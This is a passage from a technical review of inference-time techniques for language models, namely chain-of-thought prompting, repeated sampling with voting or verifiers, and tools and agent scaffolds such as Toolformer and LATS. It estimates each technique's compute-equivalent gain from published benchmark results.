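
The result for dots no longer holds for every model. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested questions that require a model to recall two numbers and add them. Fifty dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1 to 24.1 percent, and counting raised Kimi K2's from 27.3 to 35.6 percent. Some models can evidently use the extra computation even when the added text is unrelated to the problem.

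### Where the 9 and the 67 come from

Wei and colleagues tested PaLM at three sizes. The table gives its scores on GSM8K and on letter concatenation, in which the model joins the last letters of the words in a name, so "Amy Brown" becomes "yn".

| PaLM parameters | GSM8K, plain | GSM8K, chain of thought | Letters, plain | Letters, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% | 2.6% | about 18% |
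| 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% | 6.8% | about 85% |
| 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% | 7.6% | about 99% |

On GSM8K, chain-of-thought prompting raised the score of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model by 20.3 points, while scaling to 540 billion parameters without it added only 8.3. The smaller model with chain of thought therefore outscored the larger one without it, which had used about 9 times (540/62) as much training compute. Davidson and colleagues report this ratio as a lower bound on the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), with the undertrained PaLM-540B as the baseline.

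The size of the winning margin does not affect this bound. The 62-billion-parameter model won by 12 points on GSM8K and by 1.1 points on MAWPS, another collection of word problems, and both results give a CEG of about 9.

On letter concatenation, the smallest PaLM model (8 billion parameters) scored about 18 percent with chain of thought, while the largest (540 billion) scored 7.6 percent without it. The ratio of their sizes gives a CEG above 67. Wei and colleagues call this a toy task because the examples spell out the whole procedure and the model only has to repeat it with new letters. Without chain of thought, PaLM gained only 5 points from 67 times the compute, so almost any technique that worked at all would have had a high CEG.

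### What the written steps cost

Chain-of-thought prompting increases inference compute because the model writes out its steps. Davidson and colleagues compared the lengths of the worked solutions and the bare answers in the prompts, and estimated that inference takes up to ten times as much compute. This estimate excludes the extra compute for reading a longer prompt.

The smaller PaLM used a ninth of the larger model's training compute and scored 12 points higher, but each answer took slightly more inference compute because it used ten times as many tokens. By the 2N rule, a 50-token solution from the 62-billion-parameter model takes about 6.2 trillion operations, compared with about 5.4 trillion for a five-token answer from the 540-billion-parameter model.

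### Why small models gained little or lost

Chain-of-thought prompting slightly lowered the smallest PaLM model's score on GSM8K. It also lowered the scores of GPT-3 models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. The 6.7-billion-parameter model fell from 4.0 to 2.4 percent, while the 175-billion-parameter model rose from 15.6 to 46.9 percent. Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent but illogical solutions. These models were weak at arithmetic, failed even at simple symbol tasks, and often repeated themselves or never reached a final answer.

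A rough calculation shows why size matters so much. Suppose a problem takes four steps, one mistake spoils the answer, and mistakes are independent. The chance of a right answer is then the per-step accuracy raised to the fourth power. PaLM's chain-of-thought scores at the three sizes would correspond to getting 45, 74 and 87 percent of the steps right. The smallest model would thus get nearly half the steps right but solve only about 4 percent of the problems.

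The mistakes were often basic. Wei and colleagues read 45 wrong solutions by the 62-billion-parameter PaLM and found that 20 rested on a misunderstanding of the problem and 18 left out one step. When asked how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from 4 feet of wire, the model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The largest PaLM converted 4 feet to 48 inches and got 8.

This dependence on size makes any single CEG misleading. A straight line through the plain GSM8K scores rises by about 7 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. With that slope, chain of thought has a CEG of about 0.8 at 8 billion parameters, 700 at 62 billion and 300,000 at 540 billion. The last two figures are extrapolations as doubtful as those for Minerva on MATH, but the CEG clearly rises with model size. The published CEG of 9 applies only to the 62-billion-parameter model. The 540-billion-parameter model gained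 the most, but its results give no lower bound on the CEG because there was no larger plain PaLM to compare it with.

Estimating how much training compute chain of thought saves gives steadier figures. If scores with chain of thought rise in a straight line between 8 and 62 billion parameters, a model with about 24 billion would match the largest PaLM without chain of thought, using about 23 times less training compute. If scores instead stay low and then jump just before 62 billion, the saving is closer to a factor of 9.

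Chain of thought also changes the baseline for measuring other techniques. With it, PaLM's GSM8K score rises by 29 points per tenfold increase in compute, compared with 7 without it. The baseline for Minerva in the previous section has the same slope and almost identical scores to PaLM with chain of thought. Measured against the curve for direct answers, the smallest Minerva's score would represent a compute-equivalent gain of about 40× instead of 2.6×, but much of that gain would come from the prompt.

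### Asking for steps without examples

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) replaced the worked examples with a single sentence, "Let's think step by step." The model writes its reasoning after this sentence. A second prompt then contains the question, the reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", which gets the model to state a final answer that a program can read.

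The main tests used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. With the added sentence alone, its GSM8K score rose from 10.4 to 40.7 percent. Eight plain examples raised it only to 15.6 percent, and eight worked examples raised it to 48.7 percent. Most of the improvement was therefore possible without showing the model how to solve a problem. The largest PaLM rose from 12.5 to 43.0 percent with the sentence alone, well short of the 56.9 percent it reached with worked examples.

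Some apparent gains come from the format of the answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt seemed to raise the score from 12.7 to 54.8 percent. When Kojima and colleagues used a different phrase to extract the answer, the model scored 54.3 percent without the sentence and 52.3 percent with it. A CEG based on the first pair of scores would therefore include an improvement that changing the extraction phrase could produce without the added reasoning.

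### What the prompt adds to newer models

Writing out steps still helps models a great deal with math. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) told 14 models either to answer immediately or to reason first. Reasoning first raised scores by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, though it added much less outside math and logic. But they note that systems such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 already write out steps for reasoning problems without being asked, because developers train them to do so.

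Worked examples have also lost much of their value. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, told every model to reason step by step and measured what examples added on GSM8K and MATH. Once they fixed a grading problem, strong models such as the larger Qwen2.5 versions usually did as well or better without examples. Examples had seemed to help on GSM8K because the grading program took the last number in the output as the answer, while models without examples often put their answer in a marked box. Replacing half of the text in the examples with "XXX" hardly affected the largest Qwen2.5 model.

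Older models such as Llama 2 7B still improved considerably with examples, and so did the recent Llama 3.2 1B, which has about one billion parameters. Wei and colleagues had seen clear gains only at around 100 billion parameters, so that threshold seems to have been specific to the models of 2022 and how developers trained them.

In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested the effect of telling a model to think step by step. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Eight models answered each question 25 times when told to think step by step, 25 times when told to answer directly, and 25 times with neither instruction.

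Five of the models were not reasoning models. Among these, thinking step by step raised average accuracy over direct answers by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but by a statistically insignificant 4.4 for GPT-4o-mini. Responses took 35 to 600 percent longer. The models also became less consistent in some cases. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly all 25 times fell by 17.2 points. Many models wrote out some reasoning even without being told to, so the comparison with direct answers partly measures the harm done by forbidding it.

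The other three were reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. The instruction raised o3-mini's score by 2.9 points and o4-mini's by 3.1, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 3.3, and responses took 20 to 80 percent longer. An undated personal blog post, *chain-of-thought in large language models*, reports smaller effects on GSM8K. A chain-of-thought prompt moved GPT-4.1 from 94.81 to 94.88 percent, a difference of one question out of 1,319, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 from 96.16 to 96.09.

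The CEG of chain-of-thought prompting now depends heavily on the baseline. Writing out steps can still be worth a large increase in training compute on math when compared with a model that has to answer immediately, but the instruction to do so has a CEG close to 1 when compared with a model as people normally use it. A forecaster who starts from a current model's ordinary score and multiplies its training compute by 9 for chain-of-thought prompting therefore counts the same improvement twice.

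## Sampling many answers and choosing one

A model that solves a problem only some of the time will usually solve it at least once in enough attempts, but this is useful only if there is a way to pick the right attempt. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) separately measure coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is right, and precision, how often a selection method finds the right samples.

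Repeated attempts differ because the program that runs a model normally picks each token at random, using the probabilities the model gives. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. At zero, it always picks the most likely token, so every attempt is the same. Wei and colleagues' chain-of-thought scores for PaLM come from one answer per problem at a temperature of zero.

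### The chance of at least one right answer

Suppose a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one is right is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If each sample has a 2 percent chance of being right, ten samples will include a right answer 18 percent of the time, and 100 samples will include one 87 percent of the time.

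To score a whole benchmark, one has to apply the formula to each problem and then average the results. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) show in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* that applying the formula to the average success rate gives too high a figure. If a benchmark has two problems, one that the model solves half the time and one that it never solves, the average success rate is 25 percent, and the formula gives 94 percent for ten samples. The true figure is about 50 percent, because with ten samples the model almost always solves the first problem but never solves the second.

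Researchers also have to estimate p. They draw N samples for each problem, count the C right ones, and calculate how often a random choice of k samples from the N would include at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{N-C}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

If one of ten samples is right, a random five of them include it half the time. The simpler formula, 1 − (1 − p)^5, gives 41 percent with p = 1/10, and estimates made that way are too low on average.

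The spread of difficulty also determines how quickly coverage grows. Each extra sample reduces the chance of failing a given problem by the same factor, but the share of a benchmark left unsolved falls more slowly because the remaining problems are increasingly the hardest ones. If p were 50 percent for every problem, nine samples would leave 0.2 percent of them unsolved. If p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single sample would still solve half the problems on average, but the share unsolved after k samples would be 1/(k + 1), or 10 percent after nine.

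Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern on 128 MATH problems with Pythia, a family of small open models. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, while the average over all of them followed a power law,

$$-\log(\text{average pass@}k) \approx a\,k^{-b}$$

When coverage is high, the left side is close to the share of problems still unsolved. If b is 0.3, halving that share takes ten times as many samples. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that such a law appears if, and under mild conditions only if, the number of problems with a success rate near p varies as p^(b−1) for very small p. Coverage at very large k is therefore hard to forecast from a small experiment, because after 100 failures on a problem one can't tell whether the model would solve it once in a thousand attempts or never.

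### How far coverage rises

Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem on math and programming tests. On SWE-bench Lite, where a model has to fix real bugs in software projects, they sampled up to 250 separate attempts per bug. The table shows some of the largest increases, with the number of samples in brackets.

| Model | Test | Coverage with fewer samples | Coverage with more samples |
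|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% (1) | 57% (10,000) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MATH | 82.9% (100) | 98.4% (10,000) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests (programming) | 0.02% (1) | 7.1% (10,000) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% (1) | 56% (250) |

At the time, the best system limited to one attempt solved 43 percent of SWE-bench Lite. Repeated attempts with a cheap model could also cost less than one attempt with an expensive model. With the same agent program, five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 percent of the bugs for about $11 in total, while single attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 percent for $51.

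Sampling can't help if a model has practically no chance of success on a single attempt. The Pythia models solved none of the CodeContests problems, even with 10,000 samples per problem.

Some of Pythia's 57 percent on MATH is probably luck. The model has only 160 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as GPT-3, and many MATH answers are small whole numbers. Brown and colleagues checked 105 GSM8K solutions in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had reached the right answer and found valid reasoning in over 90 percent of them, including most of those for problems it rarely solved. But Llama-3-8B-Instruct is a much stronger model than Pythia, and GSM8K is an easier test than MATH.

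A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) calculated from coverage assumes that a correct answer is always chosen if one was sampled. This is realistic for formal proofs, because a proof checker such as Lean can test every sample. Programmers can run tests on code, though they may have to write the tests first for a new bug. On MATH, the only perfect checker is the answer key, which would make the model unnecessary.

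Even automatic checkers make mistakes. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 percent of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same code. On CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems they checked had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests, in some cases because the tests accepted only one of several valid outputs.

### Majority voting

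When there is no checker, the simplest way to choose an answer is to take a vote. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 chain-of-thought solutions to each problem and submitted the most common final answer. They expected correct solutions to agree with one another more often than mistaken ones.

In one GSM8K problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. At a temperature of zero, PaLM left out the last 15 miles and answered 40. Two of its random samples reached the right answer, 25. In one, PaLM subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and in the other, it placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

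| Model | GSM8K, one answer | GSM8K, vote among 40 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 (20 billion parameters) | 4.1% | 7.3% | 3.2 |
| GPT-3, code-davinci-001 | 14.6% | 23.4% | 8.8 |
| LaMDA (137 billion) | 17.1% | 27.7% | 10.6 |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 56.5% | 74.4% | 17.9 |
| GPT-3, code-davinci-002 | 60.1% | 78.0% | 17.9 |

These gains come on top of chain-of-thought prompting. With that prompting, PaLM's GSM8K score rises by about 29 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, so a gain of 17.9 points corresponds to a CEG of 10^(17.9/29), or about 4. This estimate is an extrapolation because no larger PaLM exists. (The far higher figure for Minerva with voting on MATH comes mostly from a nearly flat baseline curve.) Voting takes 40 times the inference compute, although Wang and colleagues found that five or ten samples usually gave most of the benefit.

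As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives that answer, so the vote settles on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is correct. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that accuracy approaches a limit that depends only on the model's distribution of answers.

Suppose the right answer has a probability of 40 percent and six wrong answers have 10 percent each. A single sample is right 40 percent of the time, but a vote among 40 samples, which chooses the most common answer, is right more than 99 percent of the time. Now suppose the right answer has 30 percent, one wrong answer has 45 percent, and the rest is spread across other wrong answers. A single sample is right 30 percent of the time, a vote among 40 about 13 percent, and a vote among 100 about 4 percent. The right answer is almost certain to be among those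 100 samples, but the most common answer is nearly always wrong.

Voting raises a benchmark score when the gains on problems where the right answer is the most common outweigh the losses on the others. It stops helping once more samples rarely change the winning answer. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls this limit the modal ceiling, after the mode, the statistical term for the most common value. Coverage has no such ceiling, so it can keep rising after voting stops helping.

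Wang and colleagues found that accuracy was higher when more of the samples agreed, so a user can treat a narrow vote as a sign that the answer may be wrong. They also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to the whole solution, adjusted for length. PaLM scored 74.1 percent on GSM8K with weighted votes and 74.4 percent with equal votes. The model gave similar probabilities to its right and wrong solutions, so the weights did little to separate them.

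### Training a verifier

Cobbe and colleagues trained a second model to judge the solutions, in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model, the generator, on the 7,500 GSM8K training problems.
2. They sampled 100 solutions to each of those problems and labeled each one by whether its final answer was right.
3. They trained another GPT-3 model, the verifier, to predict these labels.

For each test problem, the generator writes 100 solutions and the system submits the one with the highest verifier score. This method is called best-of-n, and it works only if the samples vary. Cobbe and colleagues stopped fine-tuning the generator after two passes through the training problems, because further training raised its score for a single answer but lowered its coverage with 100 samples.

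With this method, the 6-billion-parameter model beat the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter one. The CEG bound of 26 for verifiers comes from this result. (Dividing 175 by 6 gives 29, but 26 fits the 6.7 billion parameters that Davidson and colleagues use elsewhere for the same size of GPT-3.) The baseline is a fine-tuned model that gives one answer, so the bound measures what sampling and verification add to fine-tuning.

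Training the verifier took about 0.05 percent of the original training compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate that running the system takes 200 times the inference compute of a single answer, because the generator writes 100 solutions and a verifier of the same size reads them all. By the 2N rule, the small model with its verifier uses about seven times as much inference compute per problem as the large model answering once.

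The verifier needed plenty of training data, and with only a few training problems it did no better than fine-tuning alone. Its size mattered less, and a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that this may be because the verifier often relies on rough cues instead of checking the solution thoroughly.

That would help explain why the 6-billion-parameter system improved up to about 400 samples per problem and then got worse. A larger collection is more likely to contain a wrong solution that happens to get a very high score, and best-of-n picks it. Taking a vote among several of the top-ranked solutions reduces this risk. Voting worked best with the top three to five of 100 samples, and with about the top 30 of 3,200.

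Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, analyze the same effect in a simple statistical model. A predictor makes k random guesses at a number, and a judge favors guesses close to its own estimate of the right value. If that estimate is accurate enough, the error keeps falling as k grows. With a perfect judge that always takes the best guess, the error falls as 1/k², because the nearest of k guesses is typically at a distance proportional to 1/k and the error is the squared distance. If the judge's estimate is far off, the error falls at first and then rises, because with more guesses the judge can pick one closer to its wrong estimate. They also found that there was a best number of samples in GSM8K experiments where one language model scored another's answers.

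### Feedback on every step

A verifier trained only on whether final answers are correct learns to give high scores to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Its training labels also don't identify where a wrong solution made its mistake. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label each step of a solution as correct, incorrect or neutral, up to the first mistake. They collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to MATH problems and trained a verifier to estimate the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities. A four-step solution with 95 percent for each step scores 81 percent, but if one step gets 20 percent instead, the score falls to 17 percent.

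Lightman and colleagues used a fine-tuned version of GPT-4 to generate 1,860 answers to each of 500 MATH problems. The step-by-step verifier selected a correct answer on 78.2 percent of the problems, compared with 72.4 percent for a verifier trained on final answers and 69.6 percent for majority voting. Its lead grew with the number of samples. They also tested the methods on recent exams that GPT-4 could not have seen in its original training, using 100 samples per question.

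| Exam | Questions | Majority voting | Final-answer verifier | Step-by-step verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (competition math) | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The verifier trained on final answers did worse than a simple vote on all three AP exams. Its small overall lead over the vote comes entirely from the competition problems, which most resemble the MATH problems it was trained on. The step-by-step verifier was the best of the three methods on every exam.

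The two verifiers had different training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated it with small models pretrained with about 200 times less compute. This time they trained the verifiers on identical solutions, with labels from the large step-by-step verifier instead of people. The verifiers trained with step-by-step feedback still did clearly better.

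Davidson and colleagues base their CEG on these small models. With final-answer feedback, the small system scored 52 percent and the large one 72 percent, so 200 times the compute was worth 20 points. Step-by-step feedback added about 8 points to the small system. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the gain is

$$200^{8/20} \approx 8$$

The slope comes from only two systems. At the larger scale, where the gain was 5.8 points, the same calculation gives between 4 and 5. The figure also depends on a model with 200 times the compute, which labeled the steps for the small verifier. People made the original labels, and 800,000 labels at five seconds each would take more than 1,100 hours. None of this labeling appears in the fine-tuning compute, which Davidson and colleagues put at about 0.001 percent of the training compute. Inference takes no more compute than with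 an ordinary verifier.

### A million programs per problem

Programming contests offer a partial checker, because each problem comes with a few example inputs and the correct outputs. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a DeepMind system that generates up to a million programs for each problem and submits no more than ten. It first discards programs that fail the examples, which removes over 99 percent of them but can still leave thousands. It then runs the remaining programs on newly generated inputs, groups programs that produce the same outputs, and submits programs from different groups.

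On one set of contest problems, each tenfold increase in samples added only a few percentage points to the score. The 41-billion-parameter version solved 21.0 percent of the problems with 1,000 samples per problem, 26.2 percent with 10,000, 31.8 percent with 100,000 and 34.2 percent with a million. When the system picked its ten submissions without using the example tests, the score stayed flat however many programs it generated. Even with filtering and grouping, it solved far fewer problems than it would have with perfect selection from the same programs.

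Davidson and colleagues use results from smaller versions to estimate what the extra samples are worth. A 300-million-parameter model with a million samples per problem outscored a 9-billion-parameter model with 1,000, though the larger model had used about 100 times as much training compute. Using 1,000 times as many samples therefore has a CEG above 100 on this test. But the smaller model used about 33 times as much inference compute on each problem, even though each of its samples took much less.

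Grouping helped only when there were many programs to choose from. For a 1-billion-parameter model, it made no real difference with 1,000 samples (12.2 percent with grouping and 12.4 without), but with a million samples it raised the score from 24.2 to 28.4 percent. A CEG for a selection method is therefore specific to the number of samples, as well as to the test and model.

### Where selection stops improving

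Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing among their math samples. One was majority voting. The other two used a reward model, a verifier that scores each solution, either to pick the top solution or to weight the votes. All three stopped improving at around 100 samples. On MATH, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 82.9 to 98.4 percent, but the accuracy of the method that gained most rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

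The extra coverage comes from problems that the model solves very rarely, and on those problems, wrong solutions can make up a large share of what even a good verifier approves. Suppose 1 percent of the samples are right, and a verifier approves every right solution but also 1 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 samples, it approves 100 right solutions and 99 wrong ones, so a random choice among them is right only about half the time. More samples don't change this proportion. If only one sample in 10,000 is right, the same verifier approves about 100 wrong solutions for each right one.

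The number of samples at which selection levels off depends on the verifier. Brown and colleagues used a reward model that scored well on a standard test of reward models but hadn't been trained specifically to check MATH solutions. Lightman and colleagues did train their step-by-step verifier for this, and its lead over voting was still growing at more than 1,000 samples, although more than a fifth of the answers it chose were wrong.

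### Choosing without a perfect checker

Since 2024, many researchers have tried to close this gap by combining votes and scores. In a weighted vote, each answer gets the sum of the verifier's scores for the solutions that reach it. *Inference Scaling Laws* shows that this has a higher accuracy limit than a plain vote if the verifier gives right solutions higher scores on average. A weighted vote can still choose a wrong answer. If 30 percent of solutions reach the right answer and 45 percent reach the same wrong one, the right answer wins only if its solutions score more than 1.5 times as high on average.

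Another approach is to combine several mediocre verifiers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) introduces a method called Weaver. On tests that included GPQA Diamond, Weaver clearly outperformed majority voting and narrowed the gap between coverage and selection by 14.5 percent on average. Simply averaging the verifiers did not work well enough, which suggests that they differ a lot in reliability or share some mistakes.

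Verifiers usually score each solution separately, ignoring useful evidence in the other samples. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) describes a verifier that processes all the samples for a problem together. Compared with strong existing verifiers, it estimated each solution's chance of being correct more accurately and made better best-of-n choices.

Whether a verifier is better than a vote depends largely on how common right answers are among the samples. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares the two on GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. On Countdown, voting chose a wrong answer 24.7 percent of the time and the verifier 3.1 percent. On GSM8K, the two were nearly equal, with the verifier choosing correctly 76.5 percent of the time and voting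 75.4 percent. But on the problems where most samples were right, voting chose correctly 99.7 percent of the time and the verifier only 92.7 percent. The verifier must have made up for this on problems where right answers were in the minority, which voting tends to get wrong.

All of these results are for tasks with a definite answer. In open-ended writing, two good responses rarely match word for word, so counting identical answers doesn't work. Wang and colleagues suggested in 2022 that voting could still work if there were a way to measure whether two texts agree. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) tries this by converting each response into numbers that represent its meaning, grouping similar responses, and returning one from the largest group. On open-ended text, neither this method nor the simpler ones tested in the paper did better than a single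 sample, because the responses were too similar for the choice to matter.

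## Tools and agent scaffolds

Voting and verifiers can only choose among answers the model has written. A tool supplies something the model can't reliably produce, such as the exact result of a multiplication, today's date or the text of a web page. Scaffolds run the model repeatedly and feed the results of its actions back to it.

### How a tool call works

A language model only writes text, so a separate program has to run the tool. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, trained a model to request tools in the middle of a sentence. In the last step of the kennel problem from GSM8K, where the dogs eat 21 kilograms a day, such a call would work like this:

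1. The model writes "In a week they eat", then an opening marker, the request Calculator(21 * 7) and an arrow.
2. At the arrow, the program pauses the model and sends 21 * 7 to a calculator.
3. The program inserts the result, 147, and a closing marker.
4. The model continues from the longer text and writes "147 kilograms".

The calculator multiplies correctly, but the model still has to work out what to multiply. GPT-3's mistake on this problem was leaving out the number of dogs, which a calculator would not have prevented.

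Schick and colleagues gave GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, a handful of handwritten examples for each tool and had it insert possible calls into ordinary web text. They ran every call and kept only those whose results lowered the model's loss in predicting the following words by a set amount. For example, they kept a call that returned the length of the Nile just before the text stated it. Useful calls were rare, and more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand for the calculator. Fine-tuning GPT-J on the calls they kept produced Toolformer and took about 0.1 percent of GPT-J's original training compute.

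| Test | GPT-J | Toolformer, tools off | Toolformer | GPT-3 (175 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDiv (math word problems) | 7.5% | 14.8% | 40.4% | 14.0% |
| MAWPS (math word problems) | 9.9% | 15.0% | 44.0% | 19.8% |
| T-REx (facts) | 31.9% | 34.9% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 43.9% | 46.7% | 48.8% | 65.9% |
| MLQA (questions in Spanish) | 15.2% | 19.8% | 20.6% | 3.4% |
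| MLQA (questions in German) | 16.5% | 11.9% | 13.5% | 1.1% |

Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train and Toolformer 1.5 × 10²². Because Toolformer outperformed GPT-3 on math and factual tasks with about a twentieth of the training compute, its compute-equivalent gain (CEG) on those tasks is above 20. It did worse than GPT-3 on TriviaQA, even though it could use a search engine. Schick and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the search engine and the model's inability to refine a search that returned nothing useful.

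In MLQA, a model answers questions written in other languages about an English paragraph. A translation tool improved Toolformer's results slightly in all six languages. But fine-tuning on web text had made the model worse in some of them, and overall Toolformer did not consistently beat plain GPT-J.

GPT-J and GPT-3 belong to different model families, which makes the figure of 20 unreliable. Plain GPT-J beat GPT-3 in every MLQA language, mostly because GPT-3 failed to answer in English. By the same rule, GPT-J with no enhancement would have a CEG above 20 on MLQA. Comparing Toolformer with and without its tools is safer and still shows a large gain on math. On T-REx, however, Toolformer's tool was nearly always a second language model trained to answer factual questions, and the CEG leaves out the compute for training and running that model.

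In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model reads part of a page and issues a command, such as to run a search, follow a link or quote a passage. Plain GPT-3 didn't know the commands, so the researchers fine-tuned it on about 6,000 human demonstrations. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the best version's answers were true 75 percent of the time and both true and informative 54 percent of the time.

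The smallest WebGPT (760 million parameters), using the best of four answers, also beat the largest GPT-3, which gives a CEG above 220. But larger versions of plain GPT-3 did not give more true and informative answers, so on that measure the 220 mainly reflects the range of GPT-3 sizes. Davidson and colleagues' other figure for WebGPT, about 13, compares the effect of eight times as many demonstrations with that of a larger model, so it measures the value of more training examples rather than the browser's value.

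### What a scaffold does

A tool call gets one piece of information, while a scaffold keeps the model working on a task over many steps. To fix a bug in a program that prints invoices, it might go through this loop:

1. Plan: the scaffold gives the model the task and a list of tools, and the model writes that it will first find the function that adds up the invoice.
2. Act: the model writes a command to edit that function and run the tests, and the scaffold executes it.
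3. Read the result: the scaffold adds the output, including one failed test, to the model's input.
4. Reflect: the model writes that it rounded the price before adding tax.
5. Try again: the model writes a new version with that note in its input, and the loop continues until the tests pass or the budget runs out.

The model's parameters don't change while a scaffold runs, so anything the model finds out during a task is in the text it reads. ReAct, the simplest common scaffold, alternates between reasoning, acting and reading results. Reflexion adds written notes on failed attempts.

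Both follow a single line of attempts, so a bad early choice can spoil everything after it. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, introduced LATS, which explores a tree of alternatives. It selects a promising branch, samples several next actions, rates them, and follows the best until the attempt ends. It then updates the ratings of the steps that led there and, after a failure, has the model write a reflection for later attempts. To select a branch, it calculates

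$$\text{score} = V + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N}}$$

where V is the branch's average value so far, N is how often the search has visited it, and w controls how much the search favors neglected branches. Suppose that after ten visits to a step, one branch has a value of 0.6 from eight visits and another has 0.4 from two. With w = 1, their scores are 1.14 and 1.47, so LATS tries the second branch, which looks worse but has had less of a chance.

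Zhou and colleagues tested LATS on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming tasks. Here each action is a complete program. The model also writes a few tests of its own, and a program's value is the share of these tests it passes. After up to eight rounds of five programs each, LATS submits the program with the highest value.

| Method on HumanEval | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | – | 80.1% |
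| Chain of thought | 46.9% | – |
| ReAct | 56.9% | – |
| Reflexion | 68.1% | 91.0% |
| LATS | 83.8% | 92.7% |

With LATS, GPT-3.5 outscored plain GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues use outside estimates of training compute, 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Because GPT-3.5 with LATS beat a model trained with 10 times the compute, they put the CEG above 10. They estimate that LATS uses 80 times the inference compute of a single answer, because it generates 8 × 5 = 40 programs and each takes two calls, one to write it and one to reflect on it.

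### The estimate of 400×

The highest figure for LATS comes from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. GPT-3.5 scored 32 percent with ReAct and 71 percent with the best version of LATS. To convert these 39 points into compute, Davidson and colleagues took a slope from Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *FireAct*, where plain GPT-3.5 scored 22.4 percent and plain GPT-4 scored 37.2. That is about 15 points for an estimated tenfold increase in training compute, so

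$$\text{CEG} = 10^{39/15} = 10^{2.6} \approx 400$$

Two points can't show whether scores rise in a straight line, which is why Davidson and colleagues call the estimate very uncertain. The estimate also combines a gain over ReAct with a slope for plain prompts. Chen and colleagues also report ReAct scores of 31.4 percent for GPT-3.5 and 42.0 percent for GPT-4, and using that slope of 10.6 points instead raises the estimate to about 4,800×. Using their chain-of-thought scores, 28.0 and 45.0 percent, lowers it to about 200×.

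The test conditions also favored LATS. After each attempt, the test program reported whether the answer was right, which someone who doesn't already know the answer can't do. LATS could make up to 50 attempts at each of 100 questions, and the version that scored 71 percent searched Wikipedia only after failing to answer correctly from memory. Retrying alone doesn't explain the whole gain, since ReAct with 50 attempts reached only 38 percent.

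### Tasks that a bare model can't attempt

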